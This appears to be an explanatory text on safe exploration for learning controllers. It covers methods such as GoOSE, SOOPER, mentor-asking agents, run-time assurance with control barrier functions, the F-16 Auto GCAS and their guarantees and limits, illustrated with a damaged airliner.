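A system does not always have to map its whole safe region. If the task in the worked example needs only x = 2.2, the measurements at 0 and 2 are enough, and the controller never has to go beyond 2.2. Similarly, a damaged airliner with a very long runway ahead may not need to test whether it can fly at its normal landing speed.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause built a method called GoOSE around this idea in 2019. An ordinary optimiser that doesn't account for safety proposes a target. If the target is already certified as safe, the system goes there. If not, GoOSE looks for uncertified states that might be safe and would help it reach the target. It then takes measurements at certified states that could show whether the uncertified ones are safe. It doesn't explore states that are irrelevant to reaching the target.

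### When actions have random results

Neither GoOSE nor CoLSAFE-MDP accounts for the chance that a rover will skid. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE to systems whose actions have random results with known probabilities.

When actions have random outcomes, finding a single path home is no longer enough to ensure that the robot can return. The algorithm starts with all the states it classifies as safe. It keeps a state only if some action there might bring the robot closer to home and has no chance of taking it outside the set. Removing one state can make another fail this test, so the algorithm repeats the check until nothing changes. From any remaining state, a robot that keeps taking such actions will get home with probability 1, although it may take a long time. Before the robot moves toward a new state, the algorithm also checks every other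 state where the robot might end up.

Shinde and colleagues first tested this on a simulated ground robot that moved as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally. The robot reached its goal in all 80 trials and never entered an unsafe state. With the earlier method, which ignored randomness when planning, it reached the goal in 35% of trials and entered an unsafe state in the other 65%. These are strong results, but a system with a true failure rate of 3.7% would still complete 80 independent trials without a failure about one time in twenty.

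The version for continuous spaces no longer guarantees a way back, because tracking the exact set of returnable states would take too much computation. Over 425 simulated runs, it reached the goal 70% of the time and violated the safety limit 6.8% of the time, compared with 42% and 50% for the earlier method. Shinde and colleagues attribute the remaining violations and failures mainly to poorly chosen Gaussian-process settings. A variant that narrows its confidence intervals by 1% whenever it gets stuck raised the success rate to 88% and the violation rate to 9.9%.

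In another simulation, a robot arm had to reach across a table by pushing past containers of unknown weight without tipping any of them too far. With a moderate level of assumed randomness, the algorithm succeeded in 82% of 55 trials and tipped something in 3.6%. With a slightly higher level, it succeeded in 76% and tipped nothing. The algorithm also worked with a real arm and weighted crisp cans in two arrangements. In this task the safe region can shrink as the containers move, so a position that was safe may become unsafe.

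### Learning how the system moves

A damaged aircraft is a harder case than any of these, because the controller can no longer predict where its actions lead. Brogat-Motte and colleagues treat the motion as unknown and random. For each candidate control, their method learns where the system is likely to go, how likely it is to be in the safe region at each moment, and how likely it is to finish somewhere from which it can start again. The method tries only controls for which the lower confidence bounds on both probabilities are high enough, and from those it picks the one whose predictions are most uncertain.

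The guarantee requires at least one control known to be safe and to allow a restart, and motion that varies smoothly with time, state and control. It also requires many repeated runs of every control. In one case that Brogat-Motte and colleagues work out, the number of runs per control must grow as the cube of the number of controls tried. Ignoring constants, 1,000 controls would need a billion runs each. Their experiment tried 1,000 controls with 200 simulated runs each, so it shows how the method behaves but does not test the guarantee under that case's conditions.

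The experiment simulated a vehicle in a square area with a patch of strong random disturbance. Even the strictest setting allowed a 10% chance of the vehicle being outside the safe region at any given moment. The chance of it leaving the region at some point during a run can be higher. For example, with an independent 10% chance at each of ten moments, the vehicle would be outside at least once in 65% of runs.

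The method also learned much less under strict limits. When it predicted the safety of 1,000 controls, the mean squared error was 0.70 with the 10% limit and 0.002 with no limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.70 is worse than always guessing one half. The error probably comes more from rating safe controls as unsafe than from the reverse, since the method's estimates tend toward zero far from its data and an estimate of zero marks a control as unsafe.

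### Where does the smoothness constant come from?

All of these guarantees depend on assumptions about how quickly safety can change, which the system cannot fully check from inside its known safe region. Suppose the margin in the worked example follows 2 − 0.8x only as far as x = 2.1 and then falls with a slope of 10, a drop as abrupt as a stall can be. The system would get the same measurements at 0 and 2 and would still certify everything up to 2.4, but the true limit would be about 2.13.

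Designers often leave L out, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did, and let the Gaussian process determine how far each measurement reaches. The assumption then moves into the kernel and the bound B. Their 2016 paper uses a tighter formula than the original one:

√β = B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where σ is now the size of the measurement noise. If B is too small, every interval is too narrow. *PACSBO* describes the same trade-off as the table above: *PACSBO* (2024) notes that too high a bound makes the search overly cautious and too low a bound may make it unsafe.

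Most implementations simply set the confidence interval to a convenient width, often two standard deviations. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested this shortcut in a fairly easy simulated setting and found safety violations in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. The 30 successful quadrotor flights used the same width, so they are weak evidence that it is safe in general. The paper also notes that a designer cannot tune the width by trial and error, because the width is the main protection against an unsafe trial.

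PACSBO instead estimates B from the data as it runs. This removes one guess, but a system that has measured only gradual changes has no direct evidence about a sharp drop outside its known safe region. Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed their kernel settings before the first flight because settings fitted during the search can produce intervals that miss the true function. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot yet be guaranteed safe in practice while their safety relies on a numerical bound like B.

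Engineers can choose L better when they know the physics. For example, wind-tunnel data may show how sharply a wing stalls, and a designer can set L from the steepest part of the curve. Such data are less useful after unforeseen damage, when the system most needs to explore.

### What small steps cannot reach

An algorithm that expands outward from a safe start will not find a safe region on the far side of an unsafe one. For example, some rotating machines vibrate dangerously at a certain speed but run smoothly above it. A controller that certifies slightly higher speeds step by step will stop below the dangerous speed, even if the best operating point is above it. SafeOpt's theorem therefore guarantees only that the algorithm will find the best setting it can reach safely. An engineer who knows about the second region can add a safe setting there to the starting list, but a machine that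 must pass through the dangerous speed to reach it also needs a safe way across.

The number of settings also grows very quickly as parameters are added. The quadrotor experiment had 10,000 combinations because it used 100 values for each of two gains. Six gains with 100 values each would give a trillion. Berkenkamp and colleagues write that their algorithm is mostly applicable to problems with few dimensions, because more dimensions require more computation and make it hard to choose a suitable kernel. With a standard Gaussian process, doubling the number of measurements makes the computation take about eight times as long. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* proposes a way to choose informative safe settings without a fixed grid, but it still relies on the Gaussian process to identify which settings are safe.

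SafeOpt also assumes that f stays the same over time, so it never removes a setting from its safe set. If ice builds up on a wing, a speed that the controller certified ten minutes ago may now be too slow. Berkenkamp and colleagues' extra input can handle a change that sensors can measure, such as a falling battery level. For a change that no sensor detects, the controller would have to let old certificates expire and measure again.

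### How safe is "high probability"?

A 5% failure probability may be acceptable for a small quadrotor, but it is very high for an airliner. If 100 aircraft each explored at that risk, about five would cross a safety limit. The theorems give only an upper bound on the risk, so the real figure may be much lower. But if a designer replaces the theoretical interval with a constant one, this roughly limits the risk of each trial instead of the whole run, and the total risk can grow with every trial.

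By the 2016 formula, reducing δ a hundredfold, from 5% to 0.05%, widens the intervals by less than half. But δ covers only the risk from measurement noise. If the designer has guessed B too low or chosen the wrong quantity to measure, the real risk can be far higher than δ, however small δ is.

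## Can demonstrations, simulation or a supervisor replace exploration?

Methods that widen a known safe region require the designer to supply some knowledge beforehand, such as a safe starting point and a limit on how quickly safety can change. If the designer can supply more, the system may be able to avoid its riskiest trials. An expert could demonstrate the task, the system could crash in a simulator instead of the real world, or a supervisor could answer questions while the system runs.

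### Learning from a teacher

Abbeel and Ng, whose helicopter had broken up while a pilot explored its limits, proposed an algorithm that has no separate exploration step:

1. A teacher performs the task many times. The system records every state and action, and the teacher's average reward.
2. The system fits a model to all the data it has so far.
3. It computes the policy that earns the most reward in that model.
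4. It runs this policy on the real machine. If the average reward comes within α/2 of the teacher's, it stops. Otherwise it adds the new data and returns to step 2.

The designer chooses α, the largest acceptable shortfall. If U is the expected total reward on the real machine, then with probability at least 1 − δ the final policy satisfies

U(final policy) ≥ U(teacher) − α

and the number of rounds grows only polynomially with 1/α, 1/δ, the length of a trial and the size of the problem.

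To see why the loop ends, suppose a new policy does clearly worse than the teacher. The system could have chosen the teacher's policy in step 3, so the model must have predicted that the new policy would do at least as well. The model predicts the teacher's performance accurately because it has plenty of data from the teacher's flights. It must therefore have overestimated the new policy, which can happen only if that policy often visits states that the model predicts badly. The failed flights supply data from those states. Each state can cause only a limited number of these errors before the model predicts it well, so the failures eventually stop.

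E3, the algorithm that Abbeel and Ng argue against, first seeks out states that its model predicts badly, then switches to a near-optimal policy. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm visits such a state only if its model predicts a good reward there. It may never learn what happens in an inverted dive, because the model never predicts a good reward for one.

This restraint weakens the guarantee. If the teacher lands a damaged aircraft at 270 knots, the algorithm can stop as soon as it lands at 270 knots too, even if a landing at 230 was possible. It may do better than the teacher, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The teacher need not be very good, though. The proof only requires demonstrations that make the model accurate for at least one good policy, and clumsy flights can be enough if they pass through the right states.

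### Is it really free of exploration?

Abbeel and Ng write that, given the demonstration, "no explicit exploration is necessary". This is true in that the algorithm never picks a policy to gain information, but the proof depends on information from policies that failed. Every round except the last consists of real flights that went worse than the teacher's, and the theorem does not rule out a crash in any of them. In the mathematics, each trial lasts a fixed number of steps and then the next one begins, so a crash only lowers that trial's reward.

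The bounds are also far too loose to limit the number of failures in practice. In a toy problem with ten states, two actions, ten-step trials and a reward of at most 1 per step, the formulas in the proof require about 17 trillion demonstrations and allow up to 8 trillion failed policies when α = 1 and δ = 5%. Real problems are surely much easier than this worst case, but the evidence that the failures will be mild comes from Abbeel and Ng's experience with several dozen helicopter policies, not from the theorem.

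The theorem also assumes that the teacher and the learner fly the same machine, but an airliner that has just lost two engines handles differently from the intact one in earlier recordings. A pilot can demonstrate again by flying the damaged aircraft while the controller records, but then the pilot is doing the exploring, and the recording will cover only the speeds that the pilot has dared to try.

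### A cautious policy from a simulator

Abbeel and Ng point out that their loop resembles common engineering practice. Engineers design a controller in a simulator, try it on the machine, and correct the simulator if the controller fails. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to fall back before the controller fails. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a conservative *prior policy* that the designer has trained in a simulator or on recorded data. SOOPER learns a better policy on the real machine and returns control to the prior policy whenever the new one might become unsafe.

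Here safety means staying within a budget. Every step has a cost, for instance for hitting an obstacle, and the expected total for an episode must not exceed a limit d. Before each action, SOOPER checks whether

cost so far + γᵗ · Q(state, action) < d

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later costs count for less, and t is the number of steps taken. Q is a cautious estimate of what it will cost to take this action and then follow the prior policy for the rest of the episode. To make the estimate cautious, SOOPER adds a penalty at every predicted step in proportion to the model's uncertainty. If the check fails, the prior policy acts instead.

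Suppose, ignoring γ, that the budget is 5 and the system has used 2. For a tight turn, the model predicts a further cost of 1.5 and the uncertainty penalty is 2. The total of 5.5 exceeds the budget, so the prior policy takes over. Some episodes later, the model predicts such turns better and the penalty has fallen to 0.5. The total is now 4, so SOOPER may try the turn.

SOOPER trains the new policy inside its learned model. Each simulated run ends at the point where the prior policy would take over, and SOOPER credits the new policy with a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would then collect. The new policy therefore learns to avoid a takeover only where it can do better than the prior policy. It also receives a bonus for visiting states that the model predicts poorly. Visiting those states is still exploration, so the prior policy limits the risk of exploration but does not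 replace exploration.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SOOPER stays within the budget in every episode, while its average shortfall from the best safe policy shrinks toward zero. The proof relies on smoothness assumptions like those behind SafeOpt. It also requires a prior policy that stays within the budget in every model the designer considers plausible, and the real machine must be one of those models.

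In simulation, SOOPER started from prior policies that had learned under the wrong physics, and it stayed within budget on all five tasks. In one task, a car's prior policy came from a model that left out the interaction between the tyres and the ground. No other method that stayed within budget earned clearly more reward. SOOPER then trained a real remote-controlled race car, which took 60 commands a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, the car ended up with roughly twice the prior policy's reward and stayed within budget throughout training.

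The prior policy also helps the system learn. In a simulated navigation task, two versions that started from scratch, with only a safe policy to fall back on, failed to learn the task within 200 episodes. A version that started from the prior policy and fell back on simple braking stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

These are good results, but staying within a cost budget is a weaker standard than having no accidents. The race car's cost for touching a tyre was proportional to its kinetic energy, so a gentle bump added little to the total. The guarantee concerns the expected cost, which can stay low even if the policy occasionally incurs a very high cost. Every episode also ended with a reset. Wendl and colleagues list limits on particular states and learning without resets as open problems, and a damaged airliner presents both problems.

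### Searching a simulator for the edge

Engineers can also use a simulator to find where a learning controller fails. They vary the fault, the flight condition and the controller's settings, and look for the boundary between runs where the controller adapts safely and those where it loses control. NASA researchers have applied a statistical search of this kind to the software of the Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS), a neural-network controller that NASA flew on an F-15.

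When only one quantity varies, such as the severity of a fault, the boundary between safe operation and failure is easy to find. Testing 1,000 evenly spaced values locates it to within a thousandth of the range, and repeatedly halving the interval that contains it does the same in ten runs. But with six quantities and ten values of each, a full grid takes a million runs. A statistical search instead fits a model to the runs completed so far, estimates the chance of failure for untested combinations, and picks the next run where that estimate is most uncertain. In a simulator, this search can cross the boundary repeatedly because a simulated crash uses only computing time, whereas SafeOpt has to approach the boundary from the safe side.

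If a simulator doesn't match reality, it puts the boundary in the wrong place. For example, a controller might cope in simulation until the elevator has lost 70% of its power, but only until 55% in reality because the real actuators are slower. More simulated runs would only estimate the 70% figure more precisely. If the simulator leaves out the mechanism of failure, as one might have done with the X-15's final oscillation, the search may find no boundary.

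SOOPER tolerates a gap as large as its designer allowed for. Within that range, the gap makes the prior policy more cautious and somewhat reduces performance. In simulation, Wendl and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.25 to control signals that ranged from −1 to 1, and SOOPER still kept to its budget, although the prior policies had trained without this noise. Beyond the allowed range, the prior policy that SOOPER falls back on may itself be unsafe, and SOOPER would switch to it when a safe policy was most needed.

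Designers can allow for a larger gap, but there is a limit to how much a single policy can cover. For example, if the damage might have reversed the effect of a control, no fixed rule works both when it has and when it hasn't. A designer who tries to allow for every conceivable kind of damage may find that no safe prior policy exists.

### Deferring to a mentor

A supervisor can respond to situations as they arise. Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal ends up destroyed or incapacitated, then designed Mentee, an agent that leaves all its exploring to a mentor.

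Mentee keeps two sets of probabilities, one over possible environments and one over policies the mentor might be following. At each step it estimates how much it would learn, in the sense of how far these probabilities would shift, if the mentor took over for m steps. It then hands over control with probability

β = Σ_m Σ_k [1 / (m²(m + 1))] · min{1, (η/m) · V_m,k}

where k runs from 0 to m − 1, and V_m,k is the information that Mentee expected k steps ago from m steps of mentoring. The constant η sets how readily it defers. The weights in square brackets add up to 1 over all m and k, so β is always a valid probability. Using recent values as well as the current one makes it more likely that the mentor stays in control long enough to complete a manoeuvre of several steps. When Mentee doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

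Cohen and colleagues prove that β goes to zero and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would from the same position. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. If β stayed above some fixed level forever, Mentee would exceed that amount.

Mentee also ran on the 10 by 10 grid where three asymptotically optimal agents fell into traps. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random, so Mentee had to learn the rest itself. It deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor or any of the other three agents.

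The guarantee has two gaps. First, as Cohen and colleagues state, it makes only Mentee's exploration safe, so Mentee can still generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward. Second, as with asymptotic optimality, the comparison starts from whatever state Mentee is in, even if it has already wrecked the aircraft.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, the agent's goal is to avoid catastrophe. Each step has some probability of avoiding it, and the agent tries to keep the product of these probabilities close to that of a mentor it can ask for help. It should also need to ask on a shrinking share of steps.

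In general the agent can't have both, even if similar situations carry similar risks. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk and the other is slightly risky, and a question about one section reveals nothing about the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It must then guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrongly in about half of them. In the paper's construction, with the steepest allowed change in risk set to 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of surviving them all is roughly 1 in 77,000, whereas a mentor would be certain to survive.

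The agent can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that is simple enough to learn. The designer has to give the agent a class of candidate policies that includes the mentor's but is not so flexible that it can fit every possible record of answers. The agent predicts what the mentor would do, occasionally asks at random to improve its predictions, and always asks if the situation is unfamiliar. A situation counts as unfamiliar if it is further than a distance ε from every earlier situation in which the mentor gave the answer the agent now predicts.

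Plaut and colleagues later gave a more general proof, which lowers the bound on the number of questions but somewhat raises the bound on the risk. The random questions keep the number of wrong predictions low. The familiarity rule limits the harm from each one, since a wrong action in a familiar situation adds a risk of at most L·ε, where L again limits how quickly risk can change. The extra risk of catastrophe is therefore at most

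(number of mistakes) × L × ε

Let T be the number of steps and n the number of quantities that describe a situation. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the agent makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes and uses ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). The total extra risk is then about T^(−1/(2n+2)), and the share of steps on which it asks shrinks at the same rate.

With one quantity and a million steps, this comes to about 32 mistakes at a risk of 0.1% each, or 3.2% in total, and the agent asks for help on about 3.2% of steps. With the eight quantities that describe the airliner's state, both figures are about 46%. At 50 commands a second, a million steps take five and a half hours, and the agent would ask for help 23 times a second. Bringing both figures down to 10% would take 10^18 steps, or more than 600 million years. These are upper bounds, so a real agent might do far better, but Plaut and colleagues say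 the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect way of telling which situations are unfamiliar.

The main theorem extends the result from survival to reward. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently. An agent that falls into a trap therefore can't meet the standard just by doing its best there, which closes the second gap in Mentee's guarantee.

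### What the supervisor has to supply

All these guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor would crash on 1% of flights, an agent that matches the mentor may do so too. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* acknowledges this, and suggests that avoiding the application altogether may be better if no mentor is almost always safe. Asking for help moves the risk of exploring to the supervisor. This is an improvement if the supervisor already knows the answer, as an instructor does with a student, but someone still has to run the trial if nobody knows it.

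Unforeseen damage is such a case. If a controller had asked the crew of El Al 1862 whether their aircraft could fly at 240 knots, they would have been guessing. Cohen and colleagues raise the related problem that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and be unable to recognise the danger when someone else proposes it. A pilot who is safe to copy may therefore still be unreliable at judging a learning controller's plans.

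The theory also assumes that the mentor answers before the next action is due. At 50 commands a second, the mentor has a fiftieth of a second. Even the X-15's final oscillation left only 17 seconds for anyone to step in. A supervisor is better suited to slow decisions. At a safe height, a pilot has time to consider whether to try 240 knots, which recovery to use and when to give up, but something faster has to issue the commands during the trial.

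When no supervisor is available, an agent can abstain instead of asking, as in *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025). Abstaining always gives a reward of zero and no information, while acting gives a reward of at most 1 but can lose any amount. Their agent acts only in situations fairly close to those its existing policy handles well, and only where the evidence hasn't already shown that acting is harmful. Over time, its average loss relative to the best choices goes to zero, provided that the situations keep coming from the same fixed distribution. But they prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if every situation is far from familiar ones, and the agent then has to abstain every time. The operator of a delivery robot can accept that and keep it indoors, but an aircraft already in the air has no action that is certain to avoid a loss.

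## What can stop an exploratory action before it does damage?

Engineers can put a small program between a learning controller and the machine to overrule any command that would lead to an accident. They call this *run-time assurance*. The program can check 50 commands a second, which a human supervisor cannot do. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), the main attraction of this method is that the program enforces safety without any information about how the main controller works. That controller can be a neural network, a program that rewrites itself in flight, or a person.

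### The Simplex architecture

The usual design descends from the Simplex architecture of the 1990s. A *primary controller* is designed to perform the task as well as possible. A *backup controller*, which is simple and well verified, continuously computes a command that would bring the machine back to safety. A monitor checks for approaching danger, and decision logic chooses which command reaches the machine.

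In the standard version of run-time assurance, engineers have to verify everything except the primary controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this work gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when that controller changes. This matters a great deal for a self-adapting system, whose controller may change many times in one flight. But they add that run-time assurance should increase confidence in a controller that engineers already have some reason to think safe, not justify installing any controller at all.

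The designer also has to decide when the primary controller regains control. If it does so as soon as the danger has passed, it may immediately repeat the action that caused the danger, and control will switch back and forth between the two controllers, which wears out the actuators. Some designs therefore keep the backup in control until it has finished a manoeuvre or a person has reset the system.

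### Why must the switch come before the limit?

In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. A monitor that checked only for broken limits would report no problem.

Engineers distinguish two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state in which the machine is currently within its limits. The *safe set* is smaller and contains only the states from which some available control can keep the machine within its limits from then on. The monitor has to keep the machine inside the safe set.

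Suppose a car is moving at 30 metres per second and its backup controller can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs

v² / (2a) = 900 / 12 = 75 metres

to stop. If the brakes take half a second to respond, it needs another 15. A monitor that switches at 90 metres from the wall will just save the car, and one that switches at 80 will not, although the backup controller does exactly the same thing in both cases.

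Before passing on a command, the monitor computes the state the machine would be in one step later. If that state is in the safe set, the monitor passes the command on. If not, the backup controller acts instead, and it can still keep the machine safe because the machine has not yet left the safe set.

Engineers can compute the safe set beforehand, but this soon becomes impractical as machines get more complicated. The alternative is to simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step during operation. The simulated manoeuvre has to stay within the limits and end in a state the machine can maintain, such as at rest for a car or in a holding circle for an aircraft. This method works well when the machine changes, since the engineer only has to update the numbers in the simulation, but its forecasts become less reliable as the manoeuvre gets longer.

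For the damaged airliner, the backup manoeuvre might be to lower the nose and regain 260 knots. If that takes 1,500 feet of altitude, a trial at 240 knots has to start with at least that much to spare, plus a margin in case the damage has made the recovery slower.

### Changing the action as little as possible

Switching controllers is a blunt way to intervene. A car that can only brake as hard as possible will often brake harder than it needs to. Other safety filters pass on the permitted command that is closest to the one the primary controller asked for. If the primary controller asks for u_des, the filter looks for the u that minimises

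(u − u_des)²

among all the commands that keep the machine safe. When u_des is itself safe, the filter leaves it alone.

Many of these filters use a *control barrier function* to determine what is safe. This is a quantity h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter lets the machine approach the edge but limits how fast h may shrink, and the limit tightens as h gets smaller.

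Suppose a machine at position x must not pass x = 10, and its speed equals its command. The distance to the limit is h = 10 − x, and the rule is that h may shrink no faster than 0.5h per second. At x = 9, h is 1, so the command may be at most 0.5. The filter passes on a command of 0.3 from the primary controller unchanged, but reduces a command of 2 to 0.5.

Now suppose that damage has made the machine's response uncertain, so that it may move at anything from one to two times the commanded speed. The filter has to allow for the worse case, and every limit halves:

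| Position x | Distance left, h | Largest command, response known | Largest command, response possibly double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

If the response is unchanged, this caution slows the machine unnecessarily. A machine that always moves as fast as the filter permits would take 4.6 seconds to get from 0 to 9 if the response is known and 9.2 seconds if it is uncertain. Once measurements have shown that the machine moves at no more than 1.2 times the commanded speed, the filter can permit a commanded speed of about 0.42 at x = 9 instead of 0.25. The controller can take those measurements near x = 0, far from the limit, if the machine responds the same way everywhere.

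The example is easy because the command sets the speed directly. Most vehicles have inertia, so a command sets the acceleration, and no command can change the present speed at once. A barrier that contains only distance is then useless. Hobbs and colleagues put the speed into the barrier too. For a vehicle that can brake at 1 unit, they use

h = 2d − v²

where d is the distance to the obstacle and v the speed toward it. This h is positive exactly as long as full braking would still stop the vehicle in time. With the same 0.5 rule, a vehicle 2 units away and moving at speed 1 has h = 3 and must already brake at a quarter of full strength. Full braking would not become necessary until it was half a unit away, so the filter intervenes earlier than a last-moment switch would, but more gently.

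The designer must also show that every state in the safe set has at least one permitted command. Finding a barrier that guarantees this is the hard part of the method. If the barrier is badly chosen, there may be no permitted commands from which the filter can select the closest.

### A filter in service on the F-16

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. A computer then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

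The computer was running the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which Lockheed Martin developed with NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It is a Simplex design whose primary controller is usually the human pilot. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When the predicted path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

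Before Auto GCAS entered service in late 2014, the Air Force's tests included 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since then. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December. The US Navy will also begin installing it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week.

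The designers' first priority was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere with the pilot, and their third was to prevent collisions.

"Do no harm" means that the system does nothing unless it is confident that acting will help. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction to open-source versions for other aircraft, gives the example of an orientation sensor that the system cannot verify. If the sensor were wrong, the recovery maneuver might fly the aircraft into the ground, so the system switches itself off.

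"Do not interfere" came second because pilots can also switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various angles and speeds and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic pull-up does not count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

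A designer could set a filter to intervene much earlier with a learning controller than with a human operator, who might get annoyed and stop trusting it. But each early intervention would cut a trial short, so the controller would gain less information.

Auto GCAS is good evidence that a simple filter can protect a machine from an unverified controller, but it works under favourable conditions: the F-16 is intact, its performance is known, the terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and the engine is powerful enough for one escape manoeuvre to suffice. FAA VAIL Project notes that transport aircraft, which climb less well, need at least three manoeuvres to choose from. Even on the F-16, the system can prevent only 98% of the crashes it is meant for, according to Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

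Hobbs and colleagues list requirements that Auto GCAS must not start a recovery when the angle of attack is too high, when the aircraft is too slow, during a landing, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. A damaged airliner that is testing how slowly it can fly before it lands could meet all four conditions.

### Gathering data before the filter runs out of actions

When a model is very uncertain, a filter that guards against the worst case may reject every command, even if one of them is safe. Suppose h is 1, so the rule lets it fall by at most 0.5 per second. The model predicts that one command would change h by between −0.9 and −0.3 per second, and another by between −1.2 and +0.4. Either command might be acceptable, but the filter rejects both because each could make h fall faster than the rule allows.

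Most methods fall back on a safe backup controller at this point. The method of Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, gathers more data instead. As long as the lower end of some command's range satisfies the rule, with a small reserve, the filter works normally. When the best lower end has dropped to the threshold, the system starts to explore. It picks the command with the highest *upper* end, which is the second one here, applies it briefly, measures what happens and updates the model. If the new range for that command is −0.1 to +0.3, the filter can certify it and resume normal work. If the command turns out badly, the system tries again with a better model. (Researchers call such methods bandit algorithms, after slot machines whose payouts a player can discover only by playing.)

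SafeOpt, which widens a known safe region step by step, tests only settings it has already certified, whereas Capone and colleagues' method deliberately applies commands it has not certified. It can do this because it starts exploring while some distance remains, and each trial is too short to use up much of that distance. In the example, a trial of a hundredth of a second uses up at most about 0.012 of the remaining distance of 1, while a one-second trial could use up all of it.

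Capone and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the system never leaves the safe set and needs only a finite number of exploratory measurements. The proof requires a bound like SafeOpt's B on how irregular the unknown motion can be, a limit on how fast the state can change, a start well inside the safe set, and sufficiently fast measurements, but no backup controller or initial model of how the machine moves. Above all, the designer must supply a valid barrier function, which means that in every state some command must satisfy the rule with a margin. For the airliner, this would amount to knowing in advance that some command will always save the aircraft, and having only to find it.

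Two simulations tested the method. A car that had to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead needed about 6 seconds of intermittent exploration before the filter could work without it, and a quadrotor near the ground needed about 2. Both runs sampled every hundred-thousandth of a second, which is 2,000 times the rate of a controller that issues 50 commands a second. At lower sampling rates, some runs failed, but fewer than when the system explored with random commands.

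The paper predicts that exploratory commands will be gentle enough for the machine, since each is the safest one under the most favourable plausible model. That seems optimistic. Berkenkamp and colleagues' quadrotor crashed when its safety measure did not give adequate warning. A command that scores very well on h can still overload a part that h does not describe.

### How far can safety and knowledge extend each other?

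A system that stays strictly within its certified region will eventually stop learning anything that would let it expand that region. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) work out where the expansion stops.

An *uncertain model* lists, for each state and action, every next state that might follow. A *feasible zone* is a set of state-action pairs from which the system can stay within its limits forever, whichever of the listed next states occurs. Shorter lists allow a larger zone, and a larger zone provides more data for shortening the lists.

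The algorithm alternates between them. It computes the largest feasible zone that the current lists allow, tries every combination in that zone, and replaces each list there with the one result it observed. It then uses a smoothness constant L to shorten the lists outside the zone. Suppose one combination led to state 5 and L is 2. A combination one unit away can then lead only to states between 3 and 7. If its list also contained 8 and 9, and those were the only unsafe entries, the algorithm can remove them and may be able to add the combination to the zone.

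Yang and colleagues prove that the zone never shrinks and the lists never grow. When both stop changing, the system has reached an *equilibrium*, in which the zone is the largest the model allows and the model is the best that data from the zone can provide. They also prove that a system at the largest zone its model allows can expand that zone only if data from inside it carry information about the outside. Expansion therefore requires smoothness or a similar assumption.

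The equilibrium can cover much less than what is truly safe. In a simulation of a simple vehicle with inertia, the algorithm found the entire feasible zone in 8 rounds when L had its true value of about 1.73, and in 10 rounds when L was 1.9. With L at 2, an overestimate of 16%, it stopped after finding about 1% of the zone. The initial knowledge also had a large effect. The designers had given the algorithm an exact model for states within 2 units of the starting point, and when they reduced this to 1 unit, it found less than half a percent of the zone.

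In a pendulum simulation, the algorithm stopped after 14 rounds, having certified 52% of the truly feasible zone. Yang and colleagues give two possible reasons. Data from inside the certified part may not have been enough to certify the rest, or the algorithm may have missed some chances to shorten the lists, because shortening them perfectly is NP-hard and it uses a faster approximation.

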